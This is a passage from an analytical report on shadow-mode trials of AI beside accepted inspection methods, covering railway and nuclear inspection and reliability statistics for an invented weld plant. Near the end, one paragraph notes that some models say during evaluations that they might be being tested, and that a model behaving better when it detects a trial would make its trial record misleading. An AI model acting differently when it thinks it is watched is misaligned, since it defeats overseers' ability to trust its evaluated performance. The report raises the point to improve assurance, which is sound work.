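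Track condition seems to have improved during the trials. The association said that the defect ratio on the track involved fell from 3.08 beforehand to 0.24 over the life of the programmes. This is evidence about the effect of frequent measurement followed by prompt repair, but it does not show whether the cars or the inspectors give a more accurate assessment of a given mile. It is also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in maintenance may have contributed.

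The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) concluded that the trials had demonstrated "potential safety benefits". An advisory group met 11 times to review the results but could not agree on what should follow. In December 2025 the regulator let railways cut visual inspections from two a week to one if they also measure geometry at least monthly. Several railways had never cut visual inspections below the required number during their trials. The regulator points out that, under the new scheme, data from a railway that doesn't reduce inspections can't show that reducing them is safe.

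### Refuelling data at British reactors

Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors have cores of graphite bricks, which shrink and distort with age. Engineers can measure the fuel channels directly only during a shutdown, typically every three years, and then only a few dozen of more than 300. Refuelling provides indirect evidence more often. As a crane lowers or lifts a fuel assembly, brushes on the assembly rub against the channel wall, so the assembly's apparent weight changes slightly wherever the channel's width changes. Experts check a graph of this weight, called a fuel grab load trace, for signs of distortion.

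In *Industrial Implementation of Intelligent System Techniques for Nuclear Power Plant Condition Monitoring*, West, McArthur and Towle describe BETA, software that helps with this reading. The University of Strathclyde and the plants' operator, EDF Energy, developed it from the experts' method. It is AI only in an older sense, because much of it consists of written rules. For example, the software labels a peak as the joint between brick layers five and six if its height lies between two limits. It also compares each layer with a benchmark of normal behaviour, which engineers choose with the help of software that groups similar traces.

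BETA is an adviser, since the experts see its output and still make the decision. West and colleagues identify two faults in the manual method: only a few people can do the work, and they sometimes interpret the same trace differently, especially in borderline cases. These faults were already known and were reasons for building the software. Rules that come from the experts will also tend to repeat any mistake the experts share. A parallel run could be an unusually good way to look for such mistakes here, because direct measurements from a later shutdown would provide a reference standard for some channels.

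A simpler tool has changed practice more visibly. Software from the University of Strathclyde joins the frames of an inspection video into one picture of a fuel channel. A person working by hand needed a full working day to produce 3% to 4% of a channel image. The software covers eight layers of bricks completely in 20 minutes, and all seven stations use it for every channel inspection. It automates a clerical task, so it is weak evidence about whether software can judge the graphite. But it removed a limit of the old method, in which people could make pictures of only a small part of each channel.

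### Faults in the accepted method, and missing counts

These comparisons differ most in whether they could have revealed a fault in the accepted method at all:

| Comparison | Who could act on the tool's output? | Evidence of the truth | Discrepancies published? | Fault found in the accepted method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPRI field trial, 2022 | The lead inspection staff | The two readings only | Yes, none in the final results | None |
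| EPRI replay of old inspections | Nobody | Flaws already known | No | Missed and misjudged flaws, known beforehand |
| Ringhals, 2025 | The analysts | Known flaws in the blind test only | No | None reported |
| Elen and colleagues, 2025 | Nobody | Known flaws in mock-ups | No second method to compare | Not tested |
| US railways, from 2018 | Repair crews | Measurements at reported locations | No, only totals for each method | Many missed geometry defects |

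Only the railway trials produced new evidence from live cases of a fault in the accepted method, and the tool they used isn't AI. The nuclear trials mostly measured the AI. The existing nuclear inspections may still have faults, but a comparison with few cracks and no independent check was unlikely to find them.

Hardly anyone publishes discrepancy counts. A reader needs counts of both agreements and disagreements to analyse a run as the weld plant did. The railways' totals don't include these counts, and their prompt repairs would have distorted them anyway. Plants and their inspection contractors have an obvious commercial reason not to publish a full table of discrepancies, since it would show customers and regulators how often the accepted inspection fails.

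### The British survey of 247 uses

Plants may be running AI beside accepted methods without publishing anything. HSE's 2025 survey could have revealed such cases. Chambers and colleagues collected examples from the regulator's staff and from an anonymous online questionnaire, which they circulated mainly through LinkedIn between August and November 2024. They removed 47 invalid entries, some of which were wish lists, and kept 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors.

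Few of these uses resemble weld inspection. Health and safety management was the largest clearly defined group, at 25.9%, and consisted mostly of software that writes documents such as risk assessments. Control of plant and equipment made up 21.0% and monitoring of workers 16.2%. Maintenance systems, which include automated inspection, made up 3.6%, or about nine uses. A third of the entries fitted no category. A language model sorted the entries and was right on 84% of a sample of 100, so the smaller figures are rough.

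Respondents described many ways to keep AI under control. Some required a person to approve any safety-critical output, and some kept a non-AI system as a backup. Others tested the AI in a controlled setting before using it, compared its outputs with expected values during use, or brought in an outside reviewer. The paper describes no respondent who ran an AI system that had no authority alongside an accepted method and compared the two.

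This is only weak evidence that nobody runs AI alongside an existing method. The respondents were self-selected, and Chambers and colleagues warn that the sample does not represent industry as a whole. The questionnaire asked how people made sure their AI was reliable, but not whether they had run such trials. Many answers also gave little detail. One respondent reported that a language model wrote safety documents with more than 90% accuracy, yet the entry for assurance reads "N/A". The same entry mentions human oversight and a restriction to low-risk tasks, but not how the 90% figure was obtained.

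### Two British plans

The two use cases in ONR's 2026 report are the nearest real equivalents of the weld plant, but they are plans and have no results yet. For weld radiographs, ONR gives a target of 90% detection at 95% confidence but no measured performance.

A parallel run looks especially worthwhile for the weld project because the developers train and test their models only on images of defects. Such a test may show how well a model finds and classifies defects, but it can't show how often the model would reject a film with nothing wrong on it. At the invented plant, 9,800 of 10,000 films show sound welds, so nearly all the images the model would process there are of a kind missing from its tests. A few weeks of live films would give the developers a first estimate of the false alarm rate.

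In waste sorting, the model's current detection rate of about 80% can't be compared directly with the manual process's record of zero errors, because the 80% covers only the visual search, while the record covers the whole process, including a gamma measurement. A fair comparison would use the share of items that operators spot by eye, which ONR doesn't give.

The order of the two steps also matters. In ONR's description, the gamma detector verifies the items the AI has identified. If 1,000 items it should identify pass the camera and the model misses 200, a detector that checks only the model's picks would catch its false alarms but never examine those 200. A detector that measured everything would give far better protection. A parallel run could show how much this matters by logging the model's picks while operators go on sorting as before. It would also measure the operators' own visual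 search, perhaps for the first time.

The other waste project, which estimates how runny radioactive sludge is from video of falling drops, is at an earlier stage. Its provisional target is to characterise at least two in three drops correctly. The developers have not yet built the training data. They will probably do so by dropping materials of known runniness in a test rig, which would give them a reference standard from the start.

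Money is a strong motive for this work. Sellafield says the sludge work could save £100 million to £500 million, and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority puts the potential of automated sorting at more than £400 million. ONR found no fundamental conflict between the proposed concepts and existing regulation, but whether they can meet the requirements will depend on the detailed designs. ONR plans to review progress with its partners in the first quarter of 2027.

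## How much a parallel run can prove

How much a parallel run can prove depends mostly on how rare the AI's failures have to be. In a few months, a weld plant can gather good evidence that a model finds nine in ten defects, but it would need about 150 years to show that the same model misses only one in 10,000.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

The basic unit of evidence is the demand, one occasion on which a system has to give a correct output. Suppose a model gets through n demands without failing, and each demand carries the same unknown probability of failure, p, whatever happened on the others. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

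(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a model handles n demands without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of failure per demand is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 demands without a failure, the bound is 1 in 100. Bringing it below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, or about 47,400 if the model fails once.

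The 95% means that a model with a true failure rate exactly at the bound would produce a record this clean only one time in 20. It is not the probability that the tested model is good enough.

For a detection rate, each defective weld is a demand and each missed defect is a failure. ONR's target for the weld scheme, 90% detection at 95% confidence, allows a failure probability of 10%. That is too large for the approximation, so the exact calculation is needed. A model that finds exactly 90% of defects has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of finding 29 in a row, which is below the 5% limit set by 95% confidence. Its chance of finding 28 in a row is 5.2%, just above the limit. So 29 out of 29 is the shortest record with no misses that supports the claim. A model that misses one defect needs 45 out of 46, and a model that misses two needs 59 out of 61.

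The inspectors in the example with 10,000 films found 180 of 200 defects, or 90%. That result doesn't demonstrate a true detection rate of 90% at 95% confidence, because it is still compatible with a true rate of about 86%. To demonstrate 90%, they would have had to find at least 188 of the defects.

Good models can also fail the 29-out-of-29 test. A model that finds 95% of defects passes only 23% of the time, and one that finds 99% passes 75% of the time. A supplier whose model fails will want to try again with 29 new defects, so the plant has to count every attempt. A model that finds exactly 90% of defects should nearly always fail, but it has a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

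Because most welds are sound, the defects arrive slowly:

| Detection rate to show, at 95% confidence | Defects found without a miss | Films needed if 2% show defects | Time at 10,000 films a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 1,450 | 2 months |
| 99% | 299 | 14,950 | 18 months |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 149,750 | 15 years |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | About 1.5 million | 150 years |

These times are optimistic because they assume the plant learns of every defect, including those that the inspectors and the AI both miss. Evidence about false alarms builds up much faster. The AI wrongly rejected 300 of the 9,800 sound welds in the example, which puts its false alarm rate between about 2.7% and 3.4%.

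### Why testing can't reach the strictest targets

Some systems have far stricter targets than weld inspection. In civil aviation, the target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Two papers from 1993 argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets such a target.

Butler and Finelli's NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Engineers running a single copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still be too little data for a firm conclusion.

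Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, a system that receives ten inputs a second would meet the target after programmers removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a day in service but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. A weld model seems to qualify, since the plant produces about one film an hour and a computer could read one in seconds. But somebody also has to check whether each output was right, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than running the program. A parallel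 run also can't use this faster testing, because live cases arrive only as fast as the plant produces them.

The other paper is by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will survive a further time t is:

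t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a year without failure, the system therefore has an even chance of running another year without failure. It has a 90% chance of surviving only about 40 more days. To have an even chance of running another billion hours without failure, it must already have run a billion. An observer who expects a million hours without failure after testing for a thousand must have more or less expected them before the test began.

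One solution is to design the plant so that it never needs software this reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British nuclear guideline of the time, under which a safety case could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, showing even this level of reliability takes 30,000 demands without a failure. If a reactor's shutdown system gets one real demand a year, a parallel run will supply almost no evidence about it, so engineers have to simulate the demands.

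Winther and Fredriksen conclude from these two papers that statistical methods will have limited value for assuring AI, which is one reason they prefer to rely on the old control system. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) similarly argue that black-box tests of a machine-learning system give very low confidence. They are surely right about shutdown systems, but this view is too pessimistic for weld inspection, where the accepted standard is 90% detection and the 29 defects needed to test for this can feasibly be obtained.

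### Starting from earlier evidence

Before a parallel run begins, a plant's engineers usually know how the developers built the model and how well it performed on archived films. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) combines such prior evidence with operating experience, which partly answers the 1993 arguments.

Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for very little. The engineers state how confident they are (θ) that the failure probability is no higher than some good value ε, which is lower than the required value p. They don't have to describe the rest of their beliefs. The calculation then assumes the least favourable case, in which a good system is only just as good as ε and a bad one is only just worse than p, because clean running separates those two most slowly. After n demands without failure, the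 odds that the system meets the requirement are at least:

θ / (1 − θ) × [(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

Prior confidence in a system's safety can greatly reduce the testing needed. A company would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars kill no more people per mile than average American drivers. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million would be enough if the company were already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than this target.

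For a system that has to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, suppose the engineers have some prior confidence that it is ten times better than that. The formula gives these numbers of clean demands for 95% confidence:

| Prior confidence | Clean demands needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

So nearly all of the reduction in demands comes from what the engineers believed beforehand. With 50% prior confidence they need slightly more demands than the rule of three requires, and with 95% they need no run at all. A shorter run is therefore justified only if they can justify their prior confidence.

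This is difficult for a neural network because, as Bishop and colleagues point out, machine learning undermines the mature methods for checking conventional software against its requirements. A developer's track record is also weak support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, someone who began with no opinion should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1) / (n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successful projects, and proving that each was a success would have taken an enormous amount of operation. The assessment before operation can also be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) illustrates this with the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima.

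A narrower claim may be more useful. Bishop and colleagues estimate the chance of getting through a limited future period, such as a 90% chance that a fleet of cars will cause no accidents in the next year, rather than a failure rate for all time. Each accident-free period supports a prediction about a longer one, although a growing fleet gets through that amount of driving sooner. Cars can kill people while building up this record. A parallel run only logs the AI's failures, so it provides the first evidence without that risk.

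### When the cases stop being typical

These calculations assume that the cases in the run are a fair sample of later ones. Suppose 160 of the 200 defects in the weld example were in thin-walled pipe, where the AI found 152 (95%), and 40 were in thick-walled pipe, where it found 18 (45%). It found 170 in total, or 85%, but that rate depends on the mix of pipe. If half the defects in the next contract are in thick-walled pipe, the same model will find about 70%.

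Demands also have to be independent, and live cases often aren't. A welder with a badly set machine might make 20 nearly identical cracks in one shift. Finding all 20 is little more evidence of a model's ability than finding one, so 29 detections that include them are much weaker evidence than 29 from different welders in different weeks.

Doubt about whether tests are independent can even make a longer failure-free record less convincing. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that a cautious assessor's confidence can rise with failure-free tests, reach a maximum and then fall towards zero. Even a very good system should fail eventually, so a very long run of successes starts to suggest that each test repeats the one before. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that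 the effect disappears if the assessor accepts that the system might have no faults, and works through the example of a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% confident is fault-free. Nobody would accept that possibility for a weld model, so the plant using it should spread the parallel run over many kinds of work, not just extend it.

Conditions can also change without anyone deciding to change them, as when the scanner's lamp fades or a film supplier alters the emulsion. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, find this too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so they argue that the old record still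 provides some evidence. Their method lets assessors state how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old one, and use that confidence to carry over some of the evidence.

Evidence from an old setting may add only modestly to confidence in a new one. In an example for self-driving vehicles, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) starts with 80% confidence that a vehicle is very reliable and 90% confidence that its new surroundings are no harder than the old. After 200 clean scenarios in the new surroundings, confidence that the vehicle meets the requirement is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old surroundings raises this to about 90%, and further old evidence hardly helps. The new surroundings in this example were also easier, so a weld plant that moves from thin pipe to thick should expect less benefit from its old evidence.

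### What an update does to the record

After an update, the record from the parallel run describes a model that is no longer in use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure. In some large programs with a long history of fixes, the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

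Restarting the count after each repair is not always the strictest policy, because it discards the failure along with the successes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole history and assume the fix changed nothing. Suppose a system needs 30,000 clean demands but fails on demand 5,000. Restarting the count would require 30,000 more, while keeping the failure in it would require about 42,400 more, or 47,400 in total. With the rule of three, though, restarting is stricter if the failure comes after about demand 17,500, so careful engineers would calculate both figures and use the larger.

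Neither policy works if the model is updated often. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) judge that a company probably couldn't afford to repeat full road trials before every software release. If the weld model's supplier issues a new version every three months, the plant will never complete the 18 months it needs to show 99% detection for any version.

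A new version of the AI is easier to test in inspection because it can read all 10,000 films from the earlier run in a day. The films are as fair a test of the new version as of the old, since the AI's output never affected which films the plant made, but only while the developers haven't seen them. If the supplier retrains the model on the 30 defects that the old version missed, finding them next time proves very little. The plant can withhold some of the films from the supplier and use them to test new versions.

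### Separate estimates for each situation

An average hides the kind of weakness that the model had with thick-walled pipe. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method for estimating an AI component's performance separately in each situation, using data from shadow mode or other operation. Engineers divide the operating conditions by factors such as weather and light, and every combination becomes a situation with its own count of successes and failures. From r successes and s failures, the method calculates:

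u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

E = r / (r + s + 2) + a × u

Here u is the uncertainty, E is the expected success rate, and a is the rate the engineers assume before they have data, usually 0.5. With no data, u is 1 and E equals a. As results accumulate, u shrinks towards zero and E approaches the observed rate. If nobody is sure whether it was raining, the method splits the result between the two situations, for example by assigning 0.8 of a failure to one and 0.2 to the other. It then calculates an overall estimate by weighting each situation by how often it occurs.

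Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles of a component in shadow mode. Each of eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day had a known failure rate. The estimates settled near the true rates but stayed less certain for rare combinations. This mainly confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold.

The more interesting test used a real image-recognition model and a public collection of labelled driving pictures. These are the results for detecting people:

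| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pictures together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure of 65.3% is badly wrong for fog, although it looks extremely precise. Combining the separate estimates gave the same average with about 21 times the uncertainty, partly because the sparse data from rare situations was no longer obscured by the total.

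Herd and colleagues seem too generous in classifying performance in fog as apparently adequate but needing more data. If the true detection rate in fog were 65%, the chance of finding five or fewer out of 22 people would be below 1 in 10,000. The 22 people may have been in only a few pictures, which would weaken this calculation, but a 25% detection rate is still hard to call adequate.

The pictures came with correct labels, so the experiment skipped labelling, which is often the most expensive step in a real parallel run. The method also needs a lot of data. With three wall thicknesses, four grades of film quality and five types of defect, the weld plant would have 60 situations and, on average, about three known defects in each. Showing 90% detection in every situation would take at least 1,740 defects, or 87,000 films. Assigning results to the wrong situation makes hard conditions look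 easier than they are. Old results count as much as new ones, so a slow decline can go unnoticed. The method gives no estimate for a situation that nobody thought to define. A plant would do better to choose three or four divisions that engineers expect to matter, such as wall thickness, than to split the data as finely as it can.

### Actions that never happen

A bigger run solves many of these problems, but some questions stay open however long a system runs without authority. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) illustrates this with a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If nothing interferes with what follows, the recorded data show whether the output was right. But if the car brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash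 or may have been pointless. Whoever assesses the monitor then has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the simulation.

In a parallel run, only the accepted method can intervene. If the AI warns of rising pressure and the existing controller opens a valve a second later, nobody can tell from the data whether the warning was justified.

A controller is harder to judge than a monitor because each of its actions changes the next reading it receives. In one example, incoming gas raises the pressure in a tank by 0.5 bar a minute. Each 10% of opening on the outlet valve lowers the pressure by 0.1 bar a minute, so the existing controller keeps it steady at 10 bar by holding the valve at 50%. A safety system shuts the process down at 12 bar. An AI controller runs in parallel for a month and outputs a valve opening of 45% every minute.

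Each discrepancy is only five percentage points, but if the AI were in charge and didn't correct for the rising pressure, the pressure would increase by 0.05 bar a minute and reach 12 bar after 40 minutes, shutting down the plant. A competent controller would prevent this by opening the valve further as soon as the pressure reached 10.1 bar. We can't tell from the log whether the AI would do the same, because the old controller kept the pressure at 10 bar all month and the AI never received any other reading.

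Engineers can connect the AI to a simulated tank and let it operate the valve there. This is well worth doing, but the result is only as reliable as the simulation, and the parallel run adds little beyond realistic starting conditions.

An inspection model mostly avoids this problem. Weld 212 is either cracked or sound, whatever the model's output, so a plant can score the model film by film. The run leaves out only the consequences of acting on that output. The AI in the example rejected 470 films and the inspectors rejected 280, so if the AI had made the decisions, 190 more joints would have gone for repair. The run doesn't show how many of those repairs would have left a weld worse than the original.

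### People and models that behave differently in a trial

People will also work differently once the AI has authority. During the run, inspectors read every film and never see the AI's output. Afterwards they may read only the films the AI flags, knowing that it flagged them, and have far less practice with ordinary ones. The experiments with mammograms and circuit boards suggest that this could change their accuracy a great deal, so the 90% detection rate from the run may no longer apply. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about alarms, whose effect on risk depends on the operators' training and the display as well as on how often the alarm is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby add that people adapt to a system and find uses for it that its designers never intended. A blinded run can't measure these effects because it is designed to prevent them.

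The weld model can't distinguish a trial from service because it gets the same scans in both, but a general-purpose AI model that reads instructions and uses software tools might be able to. During evaluations, some recent models have produced text saying they might be being tested. A parallel run is harder to recognise than an artificial test because it uses real cases, but tools that can't change anything, or instructions that mention logging, could still reveal that it is a trial. If a model behaves better when it recognises a trial, its trial record may not predict how it will behave in real work.

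## When the AI may be given authority

The weld plant has good reason to let the AI call for another look at a film, but not to let it clear one. The detection rates alone, 90% for the inspectors and 85% for the AI, don't settle this, because the result depends on how the plant combines them. The blinded run of 10,000 films recorded both outputs for every film, so the plant can work out what other arrangements would have done:

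| Arrangement | Films people read | Defects found, out of 200 | Sound welds rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors alone | 10,000 | 180 | 100 |
| AI alone | None | 170 | 300 |
| AI clears films, inspectors decide on the rest | 470 | 158 | 40 |
| Inspectors decide, and a second inspector reads films that only the AI rejected | 10,272 | About 186 | Slightly over 100 |

The last row assumes that the second inspector finds half of the 12 defects that only the AI found. The row above it shows an arrangement similar to the weld scheme in ONR's 2026 report. This arrangement saves 95% of the reading but finds fewer defects than the inspectors or the AI would alone, because it catches only the defects that both find. Inspectors might look harder at a film if they knew the AI had flagged it, but they could still find at most 170 defects, plus any that turned up in spot checks of the films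 the AI cleared.

### Four ways to end a run

Rejecting the AI is a normal outcome. The Civil Aviation Authority, which had three years' experience of trying out innovations with companies, told ONR and the Environment Agency to expect many applications to fail. A plant should reject a model that misses too much, and should often reject one that helps only a little. Adelard thinks an AI that brings marginal benefits on some inputs is unlikely to pass the ALARP test, particularly if it can also fail in new ways.

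The plant can also correct the incumbent method and keep it. To do so, it needs adjudicated results showing that the method's misses recur, and a remedy that works on welds of known condition. In the earlier example, inspectors missed nine of 30 fusion failures in thick-walled pipe. If an extra exposure from another angle reduced those misses to three, inspectors would find a total of 186 defects, as many as with the AI's help. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise using the simplest technology that suits the job, which here would be the extra exposure.

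Keeping both methods permanently makes sense if the AI finds defects that the inspectors miss and doesn't raise more false alarms than they can handle. The 272 extra readings cost £13,600 at £50 each. Finding six more defects avoids £1.2 million of expected harm if each carries the £200,000 assumed earlier for a serious crack. Adelard describes a similar use, in which the AI alerts an operator to a disagreement and the operator decides. It warns that operators who distrust the AI will ignore it, while those who rely on it may lose their skill.

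Letting the AI clear films requires the most evidence. The plant's managers have to know the detection rate for that kind of weld, how many defects both methods miss, and how inspectors perform once they see only flagged films. With the figures above, the AI-first scheme would save about £480,000 a year in film-reading costs, but the 22 additional missed defects would add £4.4 million of expected harm. For handrails, where a missed defect might do £1,000 of harm on average, the same 22 misses would add £22,000, so the scheme would be well worth adopting.

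### Criteria fixed before the run

A plant that chooses its criteria after the run can nearly always find one that the AI meets. Managers might emphasise overall agreement, leave out the films from a bad week, or pick the score threshold that would have worked best. Stopping as soon as the figures look good has a similar effect. If a plant tests for a difference ten times during a run, at the usual 5% significance level, and stops at the first significant result, it will wrongly find a difference between two equally good methods about 19% of the time.

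Adelard wants requirements to specify the range of inputs and the acceptable performance, which may differ by type of error and size of defect. The weld plant might decide that the AI may clear films of pipe supports if:

- it finds at least 90% of their defects, at 95% confidence
- it meets a separate limit for thick-walled joints
- it rejects no more than 5% of sound welds
- it still passes when every unsettled discrepancy counts against it

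The plant also needs an end date for the parallel run and a rule that leaves the inspectors in charge if the result is inconclusive. It should write down what would count as a failure by the inspectors as well as by the AI, or managers may explain away an embarrassing result. If the run reveals a danger nobody foresaw, the plant can tighten the criteria, but it shouldn't loosen them.

### Authority in steps

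In their 2023 pilot, ONR and the Environment Agency recommended introducing AI in phases. An AI system would start as an adviser, later become a supervisor, and build experience on equipment with no significance for safety, security or the environment. For structural components whose failure matters most, ONR considered it difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument in a safety case.

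ONR's 2026 report adds that operators who are very unsure how reliable the AI is should generally begin with stricter controls, and may later relax any that prove more burdensome than necessary. It suggests designing for this flexibility from the start. Operators also need to be able to tighten controls again, which would be difficult for a weld shop that has sold its light boxes.

How much authority the AI should have depends on the consequences of a failure and on whether anyone would notice it. If a failure would have a minor impact on safety functions, Adelard's route map rates the system as low risk when people or monitors can detect the failure and medium risk when they can't. If the impact would be significant, the system is medium risk when the failure is detectable and high risk when it isn't. A wrongly cleared weld looks the same as a sound one, so weld inspection gets the higher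 rating at either level of impact. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC similarly ask whether people can verify an output before anyone acts on it. In the AI-first scheme, nobody makes this check for most of the cleared films.

Each step is also a bigger change than it sounds. An AI's record as an adviser shows how well people work with its advice, which is poor evidence of how well it works without them. ONR and the Environment Agency therefore want a hazard analysis for each mode of deployment, and would assume that existing training data is inadequate for a new phase unless someone demonstrates otherwise. A year of giving advice and a year of use on handrails don't show that a model is ready for pressure pipework.

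Relaxing a control can also leave no way to notice that the AI has got worse. The AI clears 9,530 films a year, including 22 with defects that an inspector would find. If inspectors re-read half of the cleared films, they find about 11 of the 22. If the AI's misses then double, they find about 22, and somebody should notice. If they re-read only 5%, they find about one before the misses double and about two after, a difference that could easily be chance.

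Films with known defects can give a faster warning, and a static model's output doesn't change with the number of these films it processes. Scanning the same set every month would reveal a failing scanner, but not that the welders had started to produce a new kind of defect.

### Whether a number can describe the AI's reliability

Participants in the 2023 pilot thought that no numerical claim could be made for an AI component at the time, and they worried that such numbers could encourage the wrong behaviour. In their report, ONR and the Environment Agency advise assuming that the AI's probability of failure is 1 where a failure could have significant consequences. They suggest, however, that an operating record might support modest reliability claims for robots with many hours of industrial operation.

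The 2026 research is mostly consistent with this. Adelard calls it "currently infeasible" for an AI component to achieve the reliability of conventional software, and it leaves the frequency of failures out of the risk ratings in its route map because that frequency may be hard to determine. However, ONR now sees indications that, in some applications, suitable safety and architectural design of the system around the AI may make it possible to show that a system containing AI is adequately safe. ONR also says that researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences.

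The 2023 view seems too strict for reading welds. An AI that finds 170 of 200 defects has a detection rate between about 79% and 90%, at 95% confidence, for the plant's current mix of work. This is a numerical claim about an AI component, and ONR's 2026 report sets the same kind of target for the weld scheme. The claim doesn't extend to other pipe or to much stricter targets.

Assuming that the AI has a failure probability of 1 makes little difference if it only prompts extra checks. The safety case then rests on the inspectors' 90%, and anything the AI adds is a bonus. If the AI clears films, the same assumption means that all 200 defects get past it, so the safety case rests entirely on pressure tests and other safeguards. ONR describes the weld scheme as one part of defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. But the plant can't both assume that the AI always fails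 and use it to clear films unless the other layers are enough by themselves.

### Arguing that the new arrangement is no worse

Often nobody can establish the truth about each case, or how good the old method was. For these situations, Lee and colleagues propose a "marginal risk" pattern for safety cases. The developer chooses an accepted comparator, justifies the choice, and measures both arrangements in the same way. The marginal risk (MR) is the difference between them:

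MR = R(new) − R(old)

The safety case then argues, at a stated level of confidence, that the difference is no larger than a margin set beforehand.

Lee and colleagues give the example of a government system for evaluating tenders. Normally two people score each bid independently and settle any differences afterwards. The pilot replaced one of them with a language model, which received the bid and the scoring criteria but no past scores, since those would have inflated its agreement with people. On 200 synthetic tenders, two people scored inconsistently 3.0% of the time, and a person and the AI did so 2.8% of the time, a marginal risk of −0.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the AI-based process alongside human review or as a partial replacement for it.

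That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Inconsistency measures disagreement, and two reviewers can agree on a wrong score. The 0.2% difference is also tiny, less than half a tender out of 200 if each tender counted once. On that count, the upper 95% limit on the AI pair's rate would be between 5% and 6%, yet Lee and colleagues report 95% confidence that the rate is below their threshold of 5%. They could have reached that confidence by counting several scores from each tender, but scores from the same tender are unlikely to be independent.

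The example also uses the threshold in a confusing way. In the pattern, the threshold limits the difference between the two arrangements, but the example compares the AI pair's whole inconsistency rate of 2.8% with the 5% threshold. If the difference could be as large as five percentage points, the new process could be inconsistent 8% of the time, nearly three times as often as the old one.

The weld plant can make a better argument of this kind, because someone can find out whether a weld is cracked. The plant can compare the AI with the inspectors without knowing the inspectors' error rate, since the AI missed ten more defects than they did, regardless of how many defects both missed. But if there were 80 defects that both missed, the inspectors would be finding only 66% of all defects, and "no worse than the inspectors" would be a very low standard.

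Showing that two methods are about equally good takes a lot of data. Suppose the AI and the inspectors have the same detection rate and that, in 17% of defective welds, one finds the defect and the other misses it, as in the example. To have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the AI's detection rate is no more than three percentage points lower, the plant needs about 1,170 defective welds, or nearly six years of films.

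Equal averages can also hide a dangerous difference. Suppose 200 defects consist of 190 gas pores and ten cracks, and each method misses 20 in total:

| | Pores missed, out of 190 | Cracks missed, out of ten | Relative harm if a crack counts as 100 pores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors | 19 | 1 | 119 |
| AI | 14 | 6 | 614 |

The marginal risk is zero if the plant counts missed defects, but the defects the AI misses do about five times as much harm as those the inspectors miss. Separate limits for pores and cracks would help, but ten cracks are too few to test the limit for cracks. Even if the AI missed the one crack the inspectors missed and five more, all five disagreements would favour the same method by chance about 6% of the time if the two methods were equally good. To get enough cracks, the plant would have to make test welds that contain them.

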